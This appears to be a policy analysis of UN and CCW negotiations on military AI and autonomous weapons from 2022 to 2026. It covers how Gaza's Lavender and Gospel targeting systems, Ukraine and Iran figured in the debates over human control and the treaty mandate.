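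In its reply, Israel asked for a "non-politicized" discussion, argued that AI could help armies comply with humanitarian law, and said the technology "should not be negatively stigmatized". It also said a responsible government should review the legality of its systems, have senior officials oversee the riskier ones, and keep them within "a responsible chain of human command and control". These commitments are close to what the IDF says its directives already require. The reply does not mention Gaza, Lavender or the Gospel, and it leaves open whether officers in Gaza met these commitments.

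Russia wrote that its forces strictly observe humanitarian law and that it saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions. It accepted that humans should control AI-based weapons, but its wording would let either a human operator or "an upper-level control system" change or stop what a weapon is doing, so the supervisor could be another machine.

Switzerland gave one of the most useful warnings, though it was not discussing a particular war. It feared that armies could build permissive readings of the law into their software, for instance by widening the definition of a lawful target or raising the level of civilian harm they accept. The software would then apply those readings thousands of times. Abraham's sources described something very similar in Gaza. If they were right, better software would not have solved the problem, because people had set the rating threshold and the limits on civilian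 deaths.

Guterres recommended that the Assembly take steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. Some states had asked for an open-ended working group, a standing forum that any member can join, while others thought a new UN process was inappropriate for the time being. That December, the Assembly chose informal exchanges.

### Three days in Geneva

UNODA held the exchange from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare describes it as the first UN gathering of its kind. Governments and campaign groups took part, but the United States stayed away. Officials and academics explained how armies use AI to find targets and to advise commanders. Many participants worried that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement and lead to more civilian deaths.

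Klare's account mentions only the war in Iran, in the description of the Maven Smart System, and it is not clear that any delegate raised it. Klare does not report anyone speaking about Gaza or Ukraine, though some participants may well have done so, since a short news report on a three-day meeting leaves a great deal out. But the organisers had asked participants to reflect on a report whose conclusions named neither war, and the meeting had no mandate to examine any army's conduct.

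The proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on the use of AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions involved in killing people. The ban would cover Lavender and Maven as well as autonomous weapons. The pledge is close to what Guterres had asked for in April 2024, but a government could abandon it at will. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and participants reached no consensus on what to do. They largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that governments spend the following months working out what the General Assembly should discuss in the autumn.

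## Gaza and Ukraine in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Both wars came up by name in the CCW's expert group. Ukraine did in March 2022, during a dispute over sanctions and travel that had little to do with weapons. Gaza did after the Lavender reports of April 2024, and it raised a harder problem because the software Abraham described may not count as an autonomous weapon.

### The invasion and the agenda

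The group met from 7 to 11 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion began. Russia blocked the usual opening of the meeting, arguing that sanctions made it harder for its experts to travel from Moscow and that this was discrimination. *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (Acheson, 2022) reported that the dispute took up two of the five days, mostly over whether to adopt the first agenda item.

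Germany replied that Ukraine was the victim and that Moscow had chosen not to send anyone. Switzerland said it had no travel restrictions that would keep Russian officials out. Britain said it had not held up a CCW conference three months earlier, when Covid rules kept its own delegates away. The French ambassador described the shelling of Ukrainian cities and the killing of children. A Ukrainian diplomat accused Russia of "the blackmailing of all of us", according to Stars and Stripes' *Future of warfare could be a lot more grisly than Ukraine* (2022).

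The chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, got the talks going by making them informal, which ended the webcast. Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022) says the campaign asked to keep the webcast and Damico agreed, but Russia refused. None of these accounts mentions a discussion of how either army was choosing its targets. Moyes's *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022) says Russia "effectively vetoed" Damico's draft conclusions in July.

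During the informal days in March, the Palestinian delegation repeated an older warning that rich countries would develop autonomous weapons and test them on people in the global south. Two years later it told the same governments that this had happened in Gaza.

### Gaza as the "real-life case"

When the experts met in late August 2024, Stop Killer Robots (2024) told them it was "horrified" by reports of Israeli decision-support systems that suggested people to strike and of officers who barely checked the suggestions. The campaign treated these systems as part of a wider problem with military AI, without calling them autonomous weapons. It then turned to Ukraine "to return to autonomous weapons systems specifically", citing manufacturers' claims that their drones could select and attack targets automatically. *No reason to delay negotiations*, a statement by the British campaign group Article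 36, makes the same distinction between the two wars. Both groups saw the wars as a reason to hurry, though their evidence on Ukraine included drone makers' sales claims.

The State of Palestine's *Working Paper* (2024), written for the annual meeting of the CCW's parties in November, presented Gaza as the "real-life case" of AI and autonomous weapons. Palestine complained that governments that championed regulation were "more comfortable speaking in theoretical terms". It asked for a binding instrument, above all to ban systems designed to target people, and for an immediate moratorium on developing them.

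The complaint about silence appears fair, since few governments named Gaza in the Security Council's debates on AI. The paper's evidence is weaker. It calls the Gospel and Lavender "the primary reason" for the large number of civilian deaths, a claim nobody had established. It also counts remote-controlled quadcopters among Israel's autonomous weapons, although a person flies them.

At the same meeting, the Organization of Islamic Cooperation's *Working Paper* (2024) referred to "autonomous weapons systems (Gospel, Lavender etc)" without arguing that the label applied. The organisation submitted it on behalf of all its members except Albania, including Pakistan and Türkiye. Pakistan had made a more general statement in August, citing a report by Guterres and warning of a future in which machines determine how wars are fought.

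Israel's main statement of policy, a 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, does not mention Gaza or answer these charges directly. Israel wrote that existing humanitarian law was sufficient for autonomous weapons and that "there is no requirement under international law that refers to 'human control'". It also wrote that anyone judging whether a weapon is lawful should consider how it is used and "the type and level of human input in the process". Palestine, which accuses the Israeli army of failing that test, could accept it as a standard.

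At the November 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties, Russia tried to control who could raise such subjects by proposing that campaign groups speak only once each, after governments had finished, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4* lists Ukraine, the United States and Germany among the many states that rejected the idea. Yet Russia had itself submitted a working paper on respect for humanitarian law in its "Special Military Operation in Ukraine", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties*.

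By August 2026 Russia had largely got what it wanted in the expert group. It accepted the rules of procedure on condition that campaign groups made no "accusations against state parties", and said a breach would void its agreement, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The chair took note and moved on. The condition did not apply to governments, but campaigners had done much to raise both wars in the talks.

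### Whether a click is human control

Palestine had made a better argument for covering systems like Lavender before the Gaza war began. In March 2023, State of Palestine (2023) proposed to the experts that a "nominal human input" should not count as human intervention. The term meant an input that adds no further information or reflection to the decision, so the result is the same as without a person. One example was a person who clicks to accept a target "without consideration of the nature of the target". Thirteen months later, Abraham's source B. described 20-second checks that came close to this.

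Lavender does not perfectly fit Palestine's own definition of an autonomous weapon, which works from sensor data and carries out the attack itself. Lavender reportedly produced only a list of people, and soldiers carried out the strikes. It meets the definition only if one treats the whole chain, people included, as a single machine. SIPRI (2025) draws roughly the same line between autonomous weapons, which operate only when a mission is under way, and decision-support systems, which work across several stages of targeting and do harm indirectly, through the people who receive their output.

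Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, offered something to each side in his draft of July 2024, which Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) reproduces. The draft definition covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation", so an army could not have escaped the rules by adding a button to an autonomous drone. Article 36 welcomed this clause as a guard against "bad-faith interpretations". The definition excluded "autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", which would have left an intelligence database outside the rules. It would probably have excluded Lavender too, unless states regarded it as part of the weapon.

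The clause on nominal human input lasted about a month. During the August session, In den Bosch presented four versions of the definition, and the last, on Friday afternoon, omitted the clause. Most of those present had wanted to keep it, according to *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024). The Red Cross complained that some of the new wording came from closed-door consultations and that most delegations "did not get to see exactly how this sausage was made". Because those consultations were closed, it is unclear which governments wanted the clause removed.

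The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS defines autonomous weapons partly by the absence of "intervention by a human operator", but does not explain that term. One government could argue that a 20-second approval is an intervention and another that it is not. The draft does make clear that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person set the parameters of its targets beforehand.

Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* quotes an earlier draft as reading "identify and/or select, and engage". The change to "identify, select, and engage" matters more for Ukraine than for Gaza. Neither wording covers Lavender, because it does not engage targets. Suppose, however, that a drone's software finds three tanks, the pilot picks one, and the software steers the drone into it. The earlier wording might cover that drone, because its software identifies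 the tank and attacks it, but the later wording probably does not, because a person selected the target.

The December draft also includes a measure for states to "prevent and mitigate" automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Much of what Abraham's sources described was automation bias. However, the measure applies only to autonomous weapons, and the officers most exposed to this bias are those who review software recommendations all day.

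Leaving such software out is defensible. A rule on nominal input would require someone to judge how carefully an officer had thought about a target, and armies rarely publish the records that would help. Covering all targeting software would also have given reluctant governments another reason to call the talks premature. But the exclusion left the worst reported practice in Gaza to the General Assembly's informal exchanges, which produced no rules in June 2026.

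### Iran and the March 2026 session

The experts met on Monday 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. According to the British think tank Chatham House (2026), a US admiral said that AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot".

Peter Asaro, the vice chair of Stop Killer Robots, said in an interview carried by Malay Mail (2026) that both countries had probably used AI to find targets, because the planning time seemed short and there were so many targets. This is a guess, since either military could have drawn up its lists long before. He also asked how thoroughly people had reviewed each target and checked that it was lawful, which is harder to dismiss. The admiral's assurance about final decisions does not settle that question, and neither did Israel's similar assurances.

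Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, connected the wars in Iran and Gaza, writing that innocent people in both places were "already paying the price of AI-enabled digital dehumanisation". The report also linked the session to a dispute between the US government and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its Claude model in fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, but US forces kept using Claude in the Iran war.

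In Geneva, the US delegation would not accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected that this was too weak to protect civilians. They had a point, because "control" implies that an officer can change or stop an attack. The American phrase describes the officer's state of mind, and an overworked officer could approve a hundred targets in an hour in good faith.

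The March session was a success for the governments that wanted a treaty. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By the end of the March session there were more than 70, including a group of African states. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes the 70 as supporting a binding standard of human control, a larger commitment than Varella reported. Stop Killer Robots later counted 66 parties to the convention among them, just enough to call a negotiating conference by majority. But governments that want to negotiate with Russia and the United States may not want to do so over their objections.

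### The experts' report

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. In a video message, Nakamitsu asked for a "concrete and meaningful outcome" and for guardrails "before these systems become more widespread". She did not mention any war. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes humanitarian law, urged governments not to weaken the definition of an autonomous weapon or narrow its scope.

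The experts adopted their report by consensus on the Friday. The next day, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The agreement was a real result after more than a decade of talks, though Løvold called the report heavily watered down.

The agreement was fragile enough that a small change in word order mattered. The draft had called for "human judgement and control", which became "control and human judgment". "Human" naturally applies to both nouns in the original, but a reader could apply it only to "judgment" in the new version. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. The worry had some basis, since Russia had told the UN a year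 earlier that "an upper-level control system" could supervise a weapon.

Türkiye went further in its closing remarks, according to another United Nations transcript. It said that the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Two years earlier, the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, speaking for members including Türkiye, had condemned the Gospel and Lavender as autonomous weapons. Türkiye now opposed the kind of treaty that Palestine wanted in response to those systems.

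### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. In his video message, Guterres called for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The Global Issues account of the message does not mention him naming any war. Three days earlier, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or in practice.

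Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that states start negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, much as it had in 2022. A clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
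| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

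The most important loss for supporters of a treaty was the word "protocol", which they had given up by two in the morning in the hope of winning over Russia and the United States. A protocol to the convention is a treaty, whereas an "instrument" may be a political declaration that binds nobody. Russia then reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Governments could still draft a treaty under the verb "elaborate", but the mandate no longer requires the result to prohibit anything.

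Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia. His details about the final hours mostly concern Russia, but other reporting supports his charge against both countries. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, said that the United States, Russia and Israel all opposed the binding rules that some 100 states wanted. It described Russian and American delegates huddled around the Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, as the deadline approached.

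Ukraine's position is harder to establish, because neither Løvold nor the Reuters and Associated Press reports describe it. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025), a joint paper on the talks from a year earlier, names 44 states at its head, including Pakistan and Palestine but not Ukraine. Ukraine depends on drones to hold off an invasion, so it has an obvious reason to hesitate over new limits, but its absence from the list does not prove that it opposed them.

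The wars appear in these reports mainly as background. Reuters noted that armies had already used "AI-assisted weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. That term could cover both Lavender and a self-guiding drone. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, referred more directly to decision support when she spoke of "AI in the targeting cycle". In the Associated Press story on ABC News, activists said that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few conflict zones but were not yet widespread.

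Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen as a disappointment, because Guterres had wanted a binding deal within the year. Stop Killer Robots criticized a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, called it an "empty agreement". Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to look outside the CCW.

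Nakamitsu's verdict makes sense given how the new mandate differs from the old. From 2024 to 2026 the experts could only draw up elements of a possible instrument, and governments have now agreed to produce the instrument itself by 2028. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had also warned that ending with no deal "would be terrible for the world". But the diplomats she congratulated had left out the two things Guterres asked for on the Monday, a binding text and clear prohibitions, and the new mandate still requires consensus.
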